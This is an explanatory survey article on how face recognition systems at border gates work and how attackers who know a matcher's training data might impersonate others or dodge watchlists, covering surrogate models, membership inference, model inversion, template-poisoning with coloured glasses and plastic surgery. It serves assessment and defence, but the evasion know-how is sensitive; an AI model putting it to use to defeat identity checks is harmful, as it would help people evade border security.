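# Biometric spoofing by attackers who know a recognition model's training data

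## How a biometric system learns, compares and decides

Biometric systems automatically recognise people by their bodies, most often by the face, fingerprints or iris. People use them to unlock phones, banks use them to open accounts, and border agencies use them to check that a traveller is the person in the passport. In biometric spoofing, an attacker deceives such a system by showing the sensor a fake or altered trait, or by feeding in a false image, to pass as someone else or avoid being recognised.

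Modern face recognisers are neural networks. A developer trains one on labelled photographs of many people, adjusting the network until it tells those people apart. Its mistakes depend partly on that collection of photographs. It tends to do well on the kinds of face and lighting that are common in the collection, and worse on those that are missing. An attacker who knows the collection, or can assemble a similar one, therefore has some basis for guessing where the system will err. How useful that guess is depends on each step between the camera and the decision, and an airport face gate illustrates most of these steps.

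### From the camera to the gate's decision

At an automated border gate, a traveller places a passport on a reader and looks at a camera. *Best Practice Technical Guidelines for Automated Border Control (ABC) Systems*, published by the European Union's border agency, Frontex, describes a capture unit that finds the face in a video frame, crops it and rotates it until the eyes are nearly level. The unit then passes on its best image, preferably one with at least 90 pixels between the centres of the eyes. The gate also reads the reference photo from the passport's chip and checks the digital signature that protects it, so an attacker who swaps the photo must also forge the signature.

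Kilany and Mahfouz (2026) report in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* that aligning faces before comparison raised the accuracy of FaceNet, an earlier face model, from 98.87% to 99.63%. Alignment therefore removed about two thirds of the model's errors.

A liveness check at some point in this sequence decides whether a sample comes from a live person. Standards call it presentation attack detection, where a presentation attack means showing the sensor a fake or altered trait, such as a photo, screen or mask. Frontex requires the face comparison but only recommends a liveness check. An injection attack bypasses the camera and feeds a false image directly into the system.

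A model called the matcher then compares two biometric samples and gives a similarity score. It turns each face into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred numbers, so that similar faces have embeddings that lie close together. The system compares a person against a stored record called the template, which is usually an embedding too. If the similarity score of the two embeddings is above a chosen threshold, the gate treats them as coming from the same person and opens. A fingerprint gate follows the same steps, except that it isolates the fingertip instead of finding the face.

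The score is meaningful only once someone has measured how often pairs of strangers reach it. *Face Recognition*, a talk by Grother (2026) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the results of four algorithms on photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. One algorithm from 2025 gave 0.4118, which on its own scale was a strong match that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. An algorithm from 2014 gave a higher score, 0.562, but failed to match the same man. Grother calls the threshold a matter of policy, because the system's owner sets it according to which mistakes the owner can accept.

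### How training arranges faces on a sphere

Training arranges the embeddings by trying to minimise a quantity called the loss. One influential loss, from *ArcFace* (2018), places all embeddings on the surface of a sphere, in a space with one dimension for each number in the embedding. Only an embedding's direction then matters, and the angle between two embeddings measures how different the two faces are. During training, the network also learns a direction for each person in the collection, called that person's centre.

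For a single image of person *y*, the loss, in the notation of *On Training Targets and Activation Functions for Deep Representation Learning* (2022), is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)}}{e^{s\cos(\theta_y + m)} + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

Here θ_y is the angle between the image and its own person's centre, θ_j is the angle between the image and the centre of another person *j*, and *s* is a scaling factor. The fraction is the right person's share of the total score over everybody in the collection, and the loss approaches zero as that share approaches one. Over millions of images, training reduces the loss by pulling each image towards its own person's centre and pushing the image and the other centres apart.

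The margin *m* makes the training task harder. Suppose an image lies 30 degrees from its own centre and 50 degrees from the nearest other one. Without a margin, the network already classifies it correctly. With an illustrative margin of 30 degrees, the formula treats the image as if it lay 60 degrees from its own centre, farther than the wrong one, so the loss stays high until training brings the image clearly closer to its own centre than to any other. *ArcFace* includes a small demonstration with eight people, about 1,500 images each, and embeddings of only two numbers. Training without a margin left the borders between people blurred, while adding the margin produced clear gaps between neighbours.

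*SphereFace* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2017) describes an ideal in which the largest distance between two images of one person is smaller than the smallest distance between images of two different people. If a matcher achieved this for everyone, some threshold would separate all faces without error, and an attacker would have little to predict. The paper notes that few algorithms come near this ideal.

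One reason is that real collections are uneven. *Minimum Margin Loss for Deep Face Recognition* (2018) describes two large public face collections in which a minority of people account for most of the images and many people have only a few. A model trained on such data fits the people with many images too closely and generalises worse to the rest. In *Range Loss for Deep Face Recognition with Long-tail* (2016), the training data held 1.7 million images of almost 100,000 people. Roughly 10,000 of them averaged 70 images each, while the other 90,000 averaged about 11. Adding more of the people with few images lowered accuracy on a standard test of photo pairs, even though it gave the network more people and images to learn from. The paper's explanation is that a larger group is more likely to include two people who look alike, and a few photos describe neither of them well. The experiment used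 an older network and a loss without a margin, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a current matcher.

Hardly anyone who walks up to the gate was in the training data, though, so what matters there is rare *kinds* of people and rare conditions. The loss gives a reason to expect trouble with these as well. It rewards the network only for telling apart the people in the collection, in the conditions of their photographs. If the collection holds few people of some kind, the network can reach a low loss while crowding them into a small patch of the sphere, and strangers of that kind will then land in the same patch, close to one another. With a rare condition such as heavy blur, the blur itself may decide where an image lands. Grother shows something of this sort: faces reduced to 32 by 24 pixels gave high scores between different people, and turning the head away from the camera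 raised both false matches and false non-matches. His slides do not trace these errors to anybody's training data, so they fit the explanation without proving it. (Error rates also differ between demographic groups.)

A model's training set is the exact collection of images and labels it learned from. The training distribution is the wider population of people, cameras and conditions from which the developer drew that set. For example, many models have been trained on MS-Celeb-1M, a public collection of about 10 million images of 100,000 people, whose distribution is roughly famous people as they appear in photos on the web. An attacker may know the distribution without knowing the set, and knowledge of the distribution is easier to get. It may be most of what matters for predicting where the model crowds different people together, because the same kinds of people would be rare in any set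 drawn from that population. Knowing the set also lets the attacker check details, such as whether a particular person was in it, and train a closer copy of the model.

How much the particulars matter depends on the type of system. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *FACESEC*, separate closed-set systems, where everyone the system will have to recognise was already in the training set, from open-set systems, where the people in training and the people in use usually do not overlap. A closed-set system for a small office might simply classify each face as one of forty employees, and anyone holding its training set holds photographs of everyone it can recognise. The airport gate is open-set. Its developer trained the matcher on other people, threw away their centres, and kept only the part that turns a face into an embedding. (Biometric testers also say "open-set" of a search in which the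 person may not be enrolled at all, a different distinction under the same name.)

### Two error rates and one threshold

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly declares a match. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly declares a non-match. Raising the threshold lowers the FMR and raises the FNMR, and a high enough threshold would reject every genuine user as well as every impostor.

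An FMR therefore means little without the FNMR at the same threshold, and official requirements specify both. Frontex asks for at most 0.1% false accepts, with no more than 5% false rejects at that setting. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/329* (2019), which governs the EU's system for registering border crossings, requires an FNMR below 1% for faces at an FMR of 0.05%. Algorithms now perform well beyond both requirements. According to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, NIST's one-to-one test now uses a default FMR of one in a million, and at that setting the algorithm ranked 112th on border photographs had an FNMR of 1.08%. That FMR is a thousand times lower than Frontex's limit on false accepts, and the FNMR is about a fifth of the false rejects Frontex allows. However, this is a laboratory result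 on stored images, and a border gate can do worse because of its camera and lighting.

Frontex tells agencies not to rely on the supplier's figures and describes a way to measure the false match rate at the gate itself. The gate temporarily keeps the passport photos of the last ten travellers and compares each new face with all of them. Each comparison is between two different people, so any match is false. Frontex recommends at least 30,000 comparisons to check a rate of 0.1%, enough to expect about 30 false matches. Checking a rate of one in a million to the same precision would take 30 million comparisons.

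All these figures describe strangers who are not trying to impersonate each other. Grother, Hom and colleagues (2021) point out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 7* that an FMR usually gives the chance of a high score between two people picked at random, perhaps with the same age, sex or race. They treat deliberate impersonation as a separate problem that needs its own measurements. An FMR of one in a million is an average over pairs, and some pairs are far more likely to match than others, so an attacker who can identify those pairs has a better chance than one in a million.

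### One face against ten thousand names

Checking the traveller against the passport photo is a one-to-one comparison. If the airport also searches each face against a watchlist of 10,000 people, that is a one-to-many comparison, and each person on the list adds another chance of a false match.

Take an FMR of 0.001%, or one in 100,000. A traveller who is not on the list fails to match any one name with probability 0.99999. If the comparisons are independent, the traveller fails to match all 10,000 with probability 0.99999 multiplied by itself 10,000 times, which is about 0.905. The chance of at least one false match is the remainder:

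$$1 - (1 - \text{FMR})^N = 1 - 0.99999^{10\,000} \approx 9.5\%$$

About 95 of every thousand innocent travellers would set off an alarm. The 0.05% FMR that the EU decision uses for one-to-one checks would flag more than 99% of them here. To reduce false alarms to one search in a thousand, the owner needs an FMR of about one in ten million.

This calculation assumes that false matches are independent, but some faces resemble many others, so false alarms fall repeatedly on the same travellers. For a given average FMR, this makes the overall share of travellers flagged lower than 9.5% and the risk for a few of them much higher. The make-up of the list matters too. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) reports that larger galleries (the sets of enrolled people that a search runs through) tend to produce higher scores because they contain more similar people.

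One-to-many search has two error rates of its own. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is, in NIST's usage, the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return a match anyway. The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to return the correct match above the threshold. Grother and colleagues measured the effect of gallery size by simulating 567 departing flights, each with a gallery of 420 passengers, and then repeating the simulation with galleries of 42,000. They held the FPIR at about 0.03% throughout. The algorithm with the fewest misses on the small galleries missed 0.13% of travellers there and 0.61% on the large ones, so its miss rate rose less than fivefold when the gallery grew a hundredfold. Enrolling several earlier photos of each passenger, where they existed, cut its miss rate on the small galleries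 to 0.02%.

### Four ways to pass as harmless

The airport uses a passport check, a watchlist, a liveness check and perhaps a model that scores each traveller's risk. Any of these can wrongly let someone through.

| How the person passes | What goes wrong | Name of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Not found on a watchlist | The list holds the person, but no score for the right entry clears the threshold | False negative identification (FNIR) |
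| Matched to an enrolled person | Two different people score above the threshold | False match (FMR), or false positive identification (FPIR) in a search |
| Judged live | The liveness check accepts a fake or altered trait | Missed presentation attack; the standards' term is attack presentation classification error |
| Scored low risk | The risk model puts a dangerous person below its alarm level | False negative of the risk model, or missed threat |

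Somebody on a watchlist who tries to avoid being recognised wants a low similarity score. This attack is called dodging, though Grother calls it evasion and Kilany and Mahfouz call it obfuscation. Somebody carrying another person's passport wants a high score. This is impersonation, whether the target is one particular person or anyone enrolled. A stricter threshold makes impersonation harder but dodging easier, so an owner who uses one matcher for both watchlists and passport checks needs two thresholds. Watchlists are even harder to defend because their operators are under pressure to raise the threshold to reduce the false alarms calculated in the previous section, and each increase means a dodger has to change less to avoid a match.

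In one-to-many search, the difficulty of impersonation also depends on whether the impersonator must match a particular person. At a boarding gate that searches a list of 420 passengers without asking for a passport, a stowaway can board by resembling any of them. Grother and colleagues note that faking a particular visa-holder's departure is harder, because a stand-in who only looks similar may match the wrong passenger or nobody.

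An impersonator in a mask must use the same mask to pass the liveness check and match the right person, so the combined success rate can't exceed the lower of the two individual success rates. The liveness check offers no protection against attackers who use their own bare faces, because there is no fake to detect. This includes an impersonator whose face happens to resemble an enrolled one closely, and someone whose face has aged and who wants to avoid a match.

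A risk score does not depend on a claim of identity, and its errors are harder to count than those of a face match. Somebody can usually establish afterwards who a traveller was, but an airport may never learn that a person it passed as harmless was dangerous.

Airline staff can also overrule the gate's refusal. Grother and colleagues describe a stand-in who fails to match and appeals to the staff, who check the documents, look at the face and would probably let the stand-in board. None of the rates in the table includes this kind of error.

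## What an attacker can know about the training, and how

To exploit any of these errors, an attacker needs some idea of when the system will make them. Tong and colleagues offer a notation for what that idea can rest on. They write a face recognition system as

$$S = f(h; D)$$

where *h* is the architecture (the network's design, such as the number and type of its layers), *D* is the training set, and *f* is the training procedure that turns the two into a working model. An attacker who lacks the originals can substitute another design *h′* and another collection *D′*, and train *S′* = *f*(*h′*; *D′*). This is a surrogate model, which stands in for the real system while the attacker prepares an attack. Transfer is the success of that attack against *S* itself. It should be more likely the more of its mistakes *S* shares with *S′*.

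Tong and colleagues distinguish four levels of knowledge: neither *D* nor *h*, only *D*, only *h*, or both. They assume that an attacker who knows both can fully reproduce *S*. But retraining would usually produce different weights (the millions of numbers that a network learns), because training starts from random values and takes the images in random order. Real attackers also know things that the four levels don't cover, so an assessor needs a finer scale.

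### A ladder of knowledge

| What the attacker knows | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The kind of population, such as celebrities in web photos | Guessing which faces and conditions the matcher handles badly |
| A sample from the same training distribution | Training a surrogate and checking those guesses on it |
| The exact training set, *D* | Training a closer surrogate, and looking up whether a given person is in the set |
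| The public pretrained model that the developer adapted | Starting the surrogate from the same weights, so that it probably inherits many of the same errors |
| The architecture, *h* | Giving the surrogate the same design |
| The weights | Computing the matcher's exact score for any image, offline and without limit, and how each pixel affects it |
| The system's answers to queries | Testing an attack on the real system and, if the answers include scores or embeddings, inferring things about the training data |

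An attacker who has the model's weights hardly needs the training set, because the model file is enough to compute every match score. Researchers call this white-box access, and call an attack without the weights black-box. The matcher's weights still don't reveal the threshold, the camera or the liveness check.

An attacker at any of the other levels may also be able to query the system, and the value of those queries depends on what the system returns. A traveller at the gate learns only whether it opened, and staff can see the attempt. A customer of an online face service may be able to submit thousands of pairs of photos a day and get a similarity score for each. An assessor should therefore record both what each answer contains and how many answers one person can collect.

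Tong and colleagues built their closed-set systems by training public face models further on photographs of 100 people. The attacker described as knowing only the architecture may have started from the same public weights, and would then have known much more than the design. The attacker without the training set also had other photographs of the same 100 people. Both details make the levels of knowledge less distinct, which matters when comparing attack success across them.

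### Where the knowledge comes from

Many face models learn from a few public collections, which overlap heavily. Dai, Taha and colleagues (2026), in *Contamination at the Operating Point*, searched for the 93,431 people of MS1MV3, a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, among the two million people of a newer collection, WebFace42M. They used a matcher trained on a third collection, with the cut-off set to wrongly flag only one in a thousand people known to be absent. The search flagged 88.6% of the MS1MV3 people as present. The true share may be lower, because when the team checked a sample of flags from a different collection by eye, it confirmed only about 69% of those it could judge. A large overlap is still to be expected, since the makers of WebFace took some of their list of names from MS-Celeb-1M.

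The origin of the photos mattered more than the size or age of the collection. Dai and colleagues flagged 60% of the people in one popular set of masked faces, which its makers had gathered from the web using lists of Chinese celebrities. They flagged at most 0.3% in three sets of people whom researchers had photographed themselves. A supplier who reveals that its matcher was trained on "public web images" therefore tells an attacker roughly where to find many of the same people. If the supplier photographed its own volunteers, the attacker would need a substitute for those photos.

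Knowing the exact training set tells an attacker something that knowing its distribution can't, because a matcher separates the people it trained on better than it separates others. Dai and colleagues took a matcher trained on WebFace42M and tested it on the people in MS1MV3, first on all of them and then on about 10,000 whom they had not found in the training set. At an FMR of one in a million, the FNMR rose from 1.38% to 19.14%. Most pairs of strangers scored about the same whether or not they were in the training set, but the rare pairs that look most alike scored higher outside it. The score that only one pair in a million exceeds was 0.31 among people in the training set and 0.53 among people outside it. Keeping the same FMR therefore required a much higher threshold, which rejected more genuine users.

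An impersonator with the training set could use this finding to avoid targets who are in it. This helps little at an airport, where nearly every traveller is outside the set. The finding matters more to the gate's owner, who may have bought the matcher based on tests with celebrities who were in its training data.

Model weights are as easy to get as photographs. Dai and colleagues downloaded several strong matchers from a public library that lists each one's training set. *Protego* (2025) describes a tool for protecting personal photos from face search. It assumes a snooper will use a downloadable model, because many good ones are free while cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure now require manual approval. If a supplier adapted one of these models, an attacker can download the original.

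If a recognition system was built on a public model, the attacker first has to find out which one. *Sample Correlation for Fingerprinting Deep Face Recognition* (2024) presents a method for owners who suspect that somebody has stolen their model. It compares how two models' outputs correlate over the same images, and it still works after the thief has trained the copy further for another task. An attacker who could collect enough outputs from a system might use the same method to compare it with each public model in turn.

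Companies also publish much about their own systems. Tang, Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Query-Free Attacks on Industry-Grade Face Recognition Systems under Resource Constraints*, assume an attacker who never queries the target but knows its type of architecture and approximate depth from research papers, technical reports and other online documents. They estimated that the computing power for a surrogate model would cost about $10,000, and found that attacks transferred less often as the surrogate's training set shrank. Procurement documents may add the supplier's name, the product version and the required error rates. An owner can check what they reveal by reading its own tender as an outsider would. The published Frontex guidelines already reveal some of this information for border gates.

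### Inferring the training set from the matcher

Even when no document names the training set, an attacker may be able to identify it from the matcher's outputs. Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026), in *Have I Seen You?*, trained 11 matchers, each on a different collection of synthetic faces, and then tried to match each one to its training collection using only embeddings. For each candidate collection, they averaged the embeddings of 500 people and measured how similar the embeddings of 500 other people from the same collection were to that average. Training pushes apart the embeddings of the people in the training set, so the collection with unusually low similarity is probably the one used. This method identified the right collection for all 11 matchers. It requires embeddings from the matcher and a list of candidates that includes the right one. The experiment used a single architecture.

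The paper also tried to identify which collection of real photographs had been used to train the image generator behind each synthetic collection. It succeeded in 6 of 11 cases. This is weak evidence of a leak, because FFHQ, a collection of real faces, was part of the training data for 7 of the 11 generators, so an attacker who always answered "FFHQ" would have been right more often.

Membership inference asks a narrower question: was this particular person, or this particular image, in the training set? For a person, the principle follows from the loss, which pulls together only the images of people in the training set. Their images should therefore form tighter clusters than a stranger's do. An attacker with *k* photographs of someone obtains their embeddings *e*₁ to *e*ₖ and computes the average similarity over all pairs:

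$$\bar{s} = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

If the average is above some cut-off, the attacker concludes that the person was in the set.

Öztürk and Marcel (2026), in *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, trained 180 matchers to test how well this works. They report the chance that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member (the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing). For fully trained matchers that had learned from 1,000 or 10,000 people, the best single statistic had an AUC of at least 0.98. With 100,000 people, it fell to between 0.64 and 0.73, and combining four statistics raised it only to between 0.68 and 0.80. The number of people affected the AUC most, followed by the length of training, while architecture and loss type made little difference. Other statistics might extract more, so these figures are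 a lower bound on the leak.

Öztürk and Marcel cite earlier work with better results. The Membership Inference Test, or MINT, examines the network's internal activity and recognised individual training images with up to 90% accuracy on three models. But such figures depend on where the non-members come from, so a fair test takes them from the same source as the members. If their photos come from another source, with more faces in profile for instance, their clusters will be looser for that reason alone. Öztürk and Marcel estimate that this difference in pose could raise an AUC of 0.71 to about 0.97 without any additional leak from training.

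Even a test with an AUC near 0.8 is a poor way to tell whether a particular person was in the training set. Suppose a test catches 60% of members and wrongly flags 20% of non-members, and that 100 of 10,000 candidates were in the training set. It would flag 60 members and 1,980 non-members, so only about 3% of the people flagged would be members. The signal is probably weaker still for a commercial matcher trained on far more than 100,000 people. The airport gate also returns no embeddings, so the attacker would need a copy of the matcher. The small closed-set office system with forty employees could be much more exposed, but anyone who works there could name most of the people in its training set without a membership test.

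### Reconstructing faces from the training set

Model inversion tries to recover what a person in the training set looks like. It applies to a classifier *T* that gives a confidence for each person it knows. Simply adjusting pixels until the confidence in person *c* is high produces unrealistic images, so modern attacks search only among realistic faces. As *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes the method, the attacker takes an image generator *G*, trained on public faces, and looks for the input *z* that minimises

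$$L_{\text{id}}(T(G(z)), c) + \gamma L_{\text{prior}}(z; G)$$

The first term is small when the classifier is confident that the generated face *G*(*z*) is person *c*. The second is small when the face looks realistic, and γ sets the balance between them. A successful attack produces a likeness of the person that doesn't have to match any one training photo.

Researchers usually score a reconstructed face by checking whether a second classifier, trained on the same people, recognises the person. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025) show in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* that this second classifier accepts many faces that look nothing like the target, because an image that misleads one classifier often misleads another with the same training. They instead had Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.0 model compare each reconstruction with four real photos. On real photographs, Gemini recognised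 the same person 94% of the time and wrongly matched different people 4% of the time. With this method, the attack success rate dropped from 91% to 28% in one test and stayed below 80% in all 27 set-ups.

Their results also show how much this attack depends on the training distribution. In seven pairs of tests against classifiers trained on the celebrity collection CelebA, the only difference was whether the generator was also trained on CelebA or on FFHQ, a collection of photos from Flickr. The CelebA generator raised the success rate by 25 to 35 percentage points in every pair, for example from 48% to 74%. An attack on another celebrity collection succeeded less than 2% of the time with a generator trained on faces from works of art. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) likewise concludes that these attacks depend on how closely the generator's distribution matches the private data.

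Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, argue that published tests understate how much models leak about their training data, because they run the same fixed attack even against defences that interfere with it. Simple changes to the attack multiplied its measured success on one collection by 1.16 to 6.59, and raised its success rate against one defended classifier from 10.5% to 69.2%. Measured success also depended on which second classifier judged the reconstructions. The usual one recognised 43% of the reconstructions from one model, while a version trained to resist misleading changes to pixels recognised 90% of the same images.

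Both of those judges were trained on the same people as the target, so Ho and colleagues' objection applies to them at least in part. But the stronger attacks also brought the reconstructions closer to the real photos in FaceNet's embedding space, which suggests that some of the improvement is real. The true rate for a well-adapted attack is therefore uncertain. An inversion rate in a supplier's report means little unless the reader knows which judge the testers used and whether they adapted the attack to the defence.

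Smith and colleagues also give the attacker the weights of a closed-set classifier. The standard attack has no target in the airport's open-set matcher, because the matcher no longer scores the people it was trained on. Rebuilding a face from a stolen template is a different and more reliable attack. In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), 67–100% of faces rebuilt from the embeddings of two face models passed as the same person. The attacker in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models* (2026) needs only a leaked embedding, queries, and public or synthetic faces to train on.

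### Using other people's faces in place of the victim's template

An attacker can also use general population data in place of the victim's stored template. In *Biometric Backdoors*, Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic (2019) studied systems that update the template by adding each newly accepted image, to keep up with changes such as age or a beard. Their attacker wears specially coloured glasses that make the system accept the attacker as the victim. The attacker changes the glasses between visits so that each accepted image moves the template a little towards the attacker's own face. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses, and still accepts the victim.

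The attacker has one photo of the victim but has never seen the template, and so doesn't know how close to the victim an image must be for the system to accept it. Lovisotto and colleagues estimated this by rehearsing the attack on other people, whose templates they could build themselves, and noting how far an image could lie from a known photo before the system rejected it. This works if a matcher spaces people fairly evenly, so that the boundary around one person resembles the boundary around another. Ten rehearsal pairs were enough. The system accepted images chosen this way at least 79% of the time, and the whole attack succeeded within ten accepted images in more than 70% of 1,000 simulated attacker–victim pairs.

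That result assumes white-box access, meaning the attacker has the network's weights and knows the update threshold. When the researchers prepared the glasses on a different network, success dropped to about 15%, and even then they had used the target itself to fit their estimate of what the system accepts, which requires queries. The test also favoured the attacker because two of the three main networks had been trained on the same collection that supplied the test faces. (The paper describes its attacker as having "zero knowledge of training data", but this refers to the victim's enrolment images, not the matcher's training set.) The experiment therefore shows that population data and one photo can replace the template, but not that they can replace access to the matcher.

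The attack would fail at the airport gate, which compares each traveller with a signed passport photo that it never updates. It is a concern for phones and office doors that do update their stored templates. Lovisotto and colleagues also found a defence for these systems. The malicious images all push the template in the same direction, and a check for this caught over 99% of attacks by the second image. The check also flagged about 7% of legitimate updates for most kinds of change, and around 14% when the user wore glasses. The researchers suggest that sunglasses were rarer in the training data, so the networks had not learned to ignore them.

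### Describing the attacker at the airport gate

These examples show why "the attacker knows the training data" is too vague to test. Tong and colleagues describe an attacker by four things, written ⟨*P*, *K*, *G*, *C*⟩: the perturbation, or what the attacker changes; the knowledge; the goal; and the capability, by which they mean whether the attacker can prepare a separate change for each face or needs one change that works for many. For somebody carrying another person's passport, and for somebody on the watchlist, the description might look like this:

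| Part | Carrying another person's passport | Avoiding the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| *P*, perturbation | Something worn on or applied to the face that staff will not question | The same, or the person's natural ageing |
| *K*, knowledge | The kind of population, a public collection like the training set, and perhaps the pretrained parent; a photo of the passport's holder | The same knowledge of the matcher, but perhaps not which photo the list holds |
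| *G*, goal | Impersonation of one person | Dodging |
| *C*, capability | One change for one face | One change for one face, or a single design for a whole group |

Neither attacker has the weights, and each gets one open-or-shut answer per attempt. An assessor should add the number of attempts, the threshold and the liveness check, which the four parts don't cover, and then consider how changing one entry would affect the threat. If the supplier's model file leaks, for example, *K* becomes white-box access and the other entries stay the same. If the attacker can inject images behind the camera, *P* expands from things a person can wear to any change in any pixel.

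The description also helps readers avoid applying the wrong test results. Many laboratory attacks alter pixels directly, with full knowledge of the model, to make a face unrecognisable. The traveller with the borrowed passport differs from that attacker in perturbation, knowledge and goal, so the success rate from such an experiment can't be used to estimate the traveller's chances.

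## How far people can alter their own faces and fingerprints

How useful it is to know a recogniser's errors depends on what the attacker can change about their body and how difficult the change is. A traveller with a borrowed passport may know exactly what kind of face the gate would accept but be unable to make their own face match it. People can change their hair in an hour, but they can't choose the distance between their eyes.

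### Weighing the cost of a change against the gain

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat this problem as a game. An institution publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. Each person, knowing the rule, may then change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so somebody whom the rule would reject gains 2 by getting accepted, and makes the change only if

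$$c(x, y) < 2$$

One example is a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home, because that number predicts success at school. Books are cheap, so parents who learn of the rule can buy many more, and the number stops being a good predictor.

For a person on a watchlist, acceptance means walking past the camera without setting off an alarm. Suppose the alarm compares only the person's hairstyle and jaw with the listed photo, and scores each from 0 to 10 for likeness. The person starts with 10 points on each. Lowering the hairstyle score by one point takes 0.1 units of effort, and lowering the jaw score by one point takes 0.6.

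| The alarm sounds if | Cheapest way to avoid it | Cost | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and jaw total 15 or more | Lose 6 points on hair | 0.6 | Yes |
| Jaw alone scores 8 or more | Lose 3 points on jaw | 1.8 | Yes, just |
| Jaw alone scores 7 or more | Lose 4 points on jaw | 2.4 | No |

The person knows the rule perfectly in every row, but in the last row that knowledge is useless. Hardt and colleagues design rules on this principle. The owner works out how far people can practically move and sets the threshold beyond their reach. However, an alarm at 7 also stops more innocent people with similar jaws. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a near-optimal rule when each state has its own price, as with books. Without that restriction, they prove that finding even a good approximation is computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*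 (2026) also considers rules that are only locally optimal.

The model assumes that people know the rule exactly. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops this assumption and has people estimate the rule from data, which is roughly the position of an attacker with a surrogate model. Uncertainty should discourage expensive changes most. If a change works with probability *p*, its expected gain is 2*p*. The haircut costing 0.6 is worth trying if it has more than a 30% chance of working, while the jaw operation costing 1.8 needs more than a 90% chance. The attacker can also try a different haircut once the first grows out.

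Some people also find it harder than others to make the same change, a difference that *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models between two groups. Someone who already resembles the passport's holder needs almost no alteration, so a criminal group may find it easier to send that person than to alter someone else.

A real face matcher compares embeddings of whole faces and doesn't score features such as the jaw separately. The only way to find out how much a haircut or an operation changes the match score is to test the matcher on people who have had one.

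### Plastic surgery

In the first large test, in 2010, Richa Singh and co-workers ran six algorithms on photographs of 900 people before and after facial surgery. The best algorithm ranked the right person first in 54.2% of searches, compared with 84.1% for people who had not had surgery, according to a table of earlier results in *Plastic Surgery* (Rathgeb, Dogan and colleagues, 2020). *A Survey on Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (Ouyang, Hospedales and colleagues, 2014) grouped matching faces across surgery with matching photographs to police sketches and infrared images.

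Surgery probably did not cause the whole drop of 30 percentage points. The photos of people without surgery came from a different collection, and other researchers later found duplicates, uneven image quality and varying poses among the surgery photos. The algorithms also predated deep networks. When Rathgeb and colleagues ran two newer matchers on the old surgery photos, a commercial system from Cognitec ranked the right person first 99.2% of the time, and ArcFace 99.5%.

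Researchers collected passport-style photos of 638 patients who had undergone one of five common types of facial surgery. At a false match rate of 0.1%, a commercial system recognised all of them after surgery, and ArcFace missed two (0.31%).

Surgery lowered the scores, though the average stayed above the match threshold of 0.36. ArcFace gave an average of 0.726 to pairs of ordinary photos and 0.580 to pairs from before and after surgery. That drop is about 40% of the gap between the ordinary average and the threshold, although some of it may come from differences between the photo collections. With a stricter threshold, a smaller drop would be enough to prevent a match. Facial bone surgery, often part of an operation to make a face more feminine, had the largest effect. One such patient's before and after photos scored close to the level of two different people on both systems, and the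 commercial system changed its estimate of the patient's sex.

*Disguised Faces in the Wild 2019* (Singh, Chawla and colleagues, 2019) describes a competition that tested face recognition on web photos of 250 surgery patients. LightCNN, a downloadable baseline model, verified only around 50% of the patients at a false acceptance rate of 0.01%, while the best entry did far better on the same photos. *On the Robustness of Face Recognition Algorithms Against Attacks and Bias* (Singh, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) attributes the baseline's figure to "deep networks", so it seems to contradict the results above.

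| Test | Photos | Matcher | FMR | Patients missed (FNMR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Web | LightCNN | 0.01% | 52.8% |
| | Web | LightCNN | 0.1% | 30.8% |
| | Web | Best entry | 0.01% | 4.4% |
| | Web | Best entry | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| Rathgeb and colleagues | Passport-style | ArcFace | 0.1% | 0.31% |
| | Passport-style | Commercial | 0.1% | 0% |

Most of the disagreement therefore comes from the matcher. The threshold explains some of the rest, especially for the weaker model, which missed far more patients when the permitted false match rate fell tenfold. Photo quality probably matters too. An unmodified ArcFace entry in the competition missed 5.2% of patients at a false match rate of 0.1%, about 17 times the share ArcFace missed on passport-style photos. However, the two ArcFace models may have been trained differently.

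ArcFace missed only 0.36% of patients in the old, poor photos from 2010, which does not fit this explanation so well. But Rathgeb and colleagues set the threshold using good photos of strangers. Strangers may reach that threshold more often in poor photos, as they did in Grother's test with very small faces, so the false match rate on the old photos may have been above 0.1%.

The type of surgery also matters, but the competition's results aren't separated by operation. In Rathgeb and colleagues' test, facial bone and eyebrow corrections affected the scores more than facelifts and eyelid corrections did. Bone and eyebrow corrections make up less than a tenth of facial surgery, so an average over ordinary patients mostly reflects operations that affect scores less.

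The most recent large test supports the reassuring results. Varghaei, Abraham-Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assessment of Aesthetic Outcomes in Facial Plastic Surgery*, collected before-and-after photos that surgeons had posted on Instagram. At a false match rate (FMR) of 0.01%, the AdaFace matcher failed to match the photos of 0.5% of patients who had only had nose surgery and 0.4% of a larger mixed group. The photos were mostly well-posed and frontal, and surgeons choose which results to publish.

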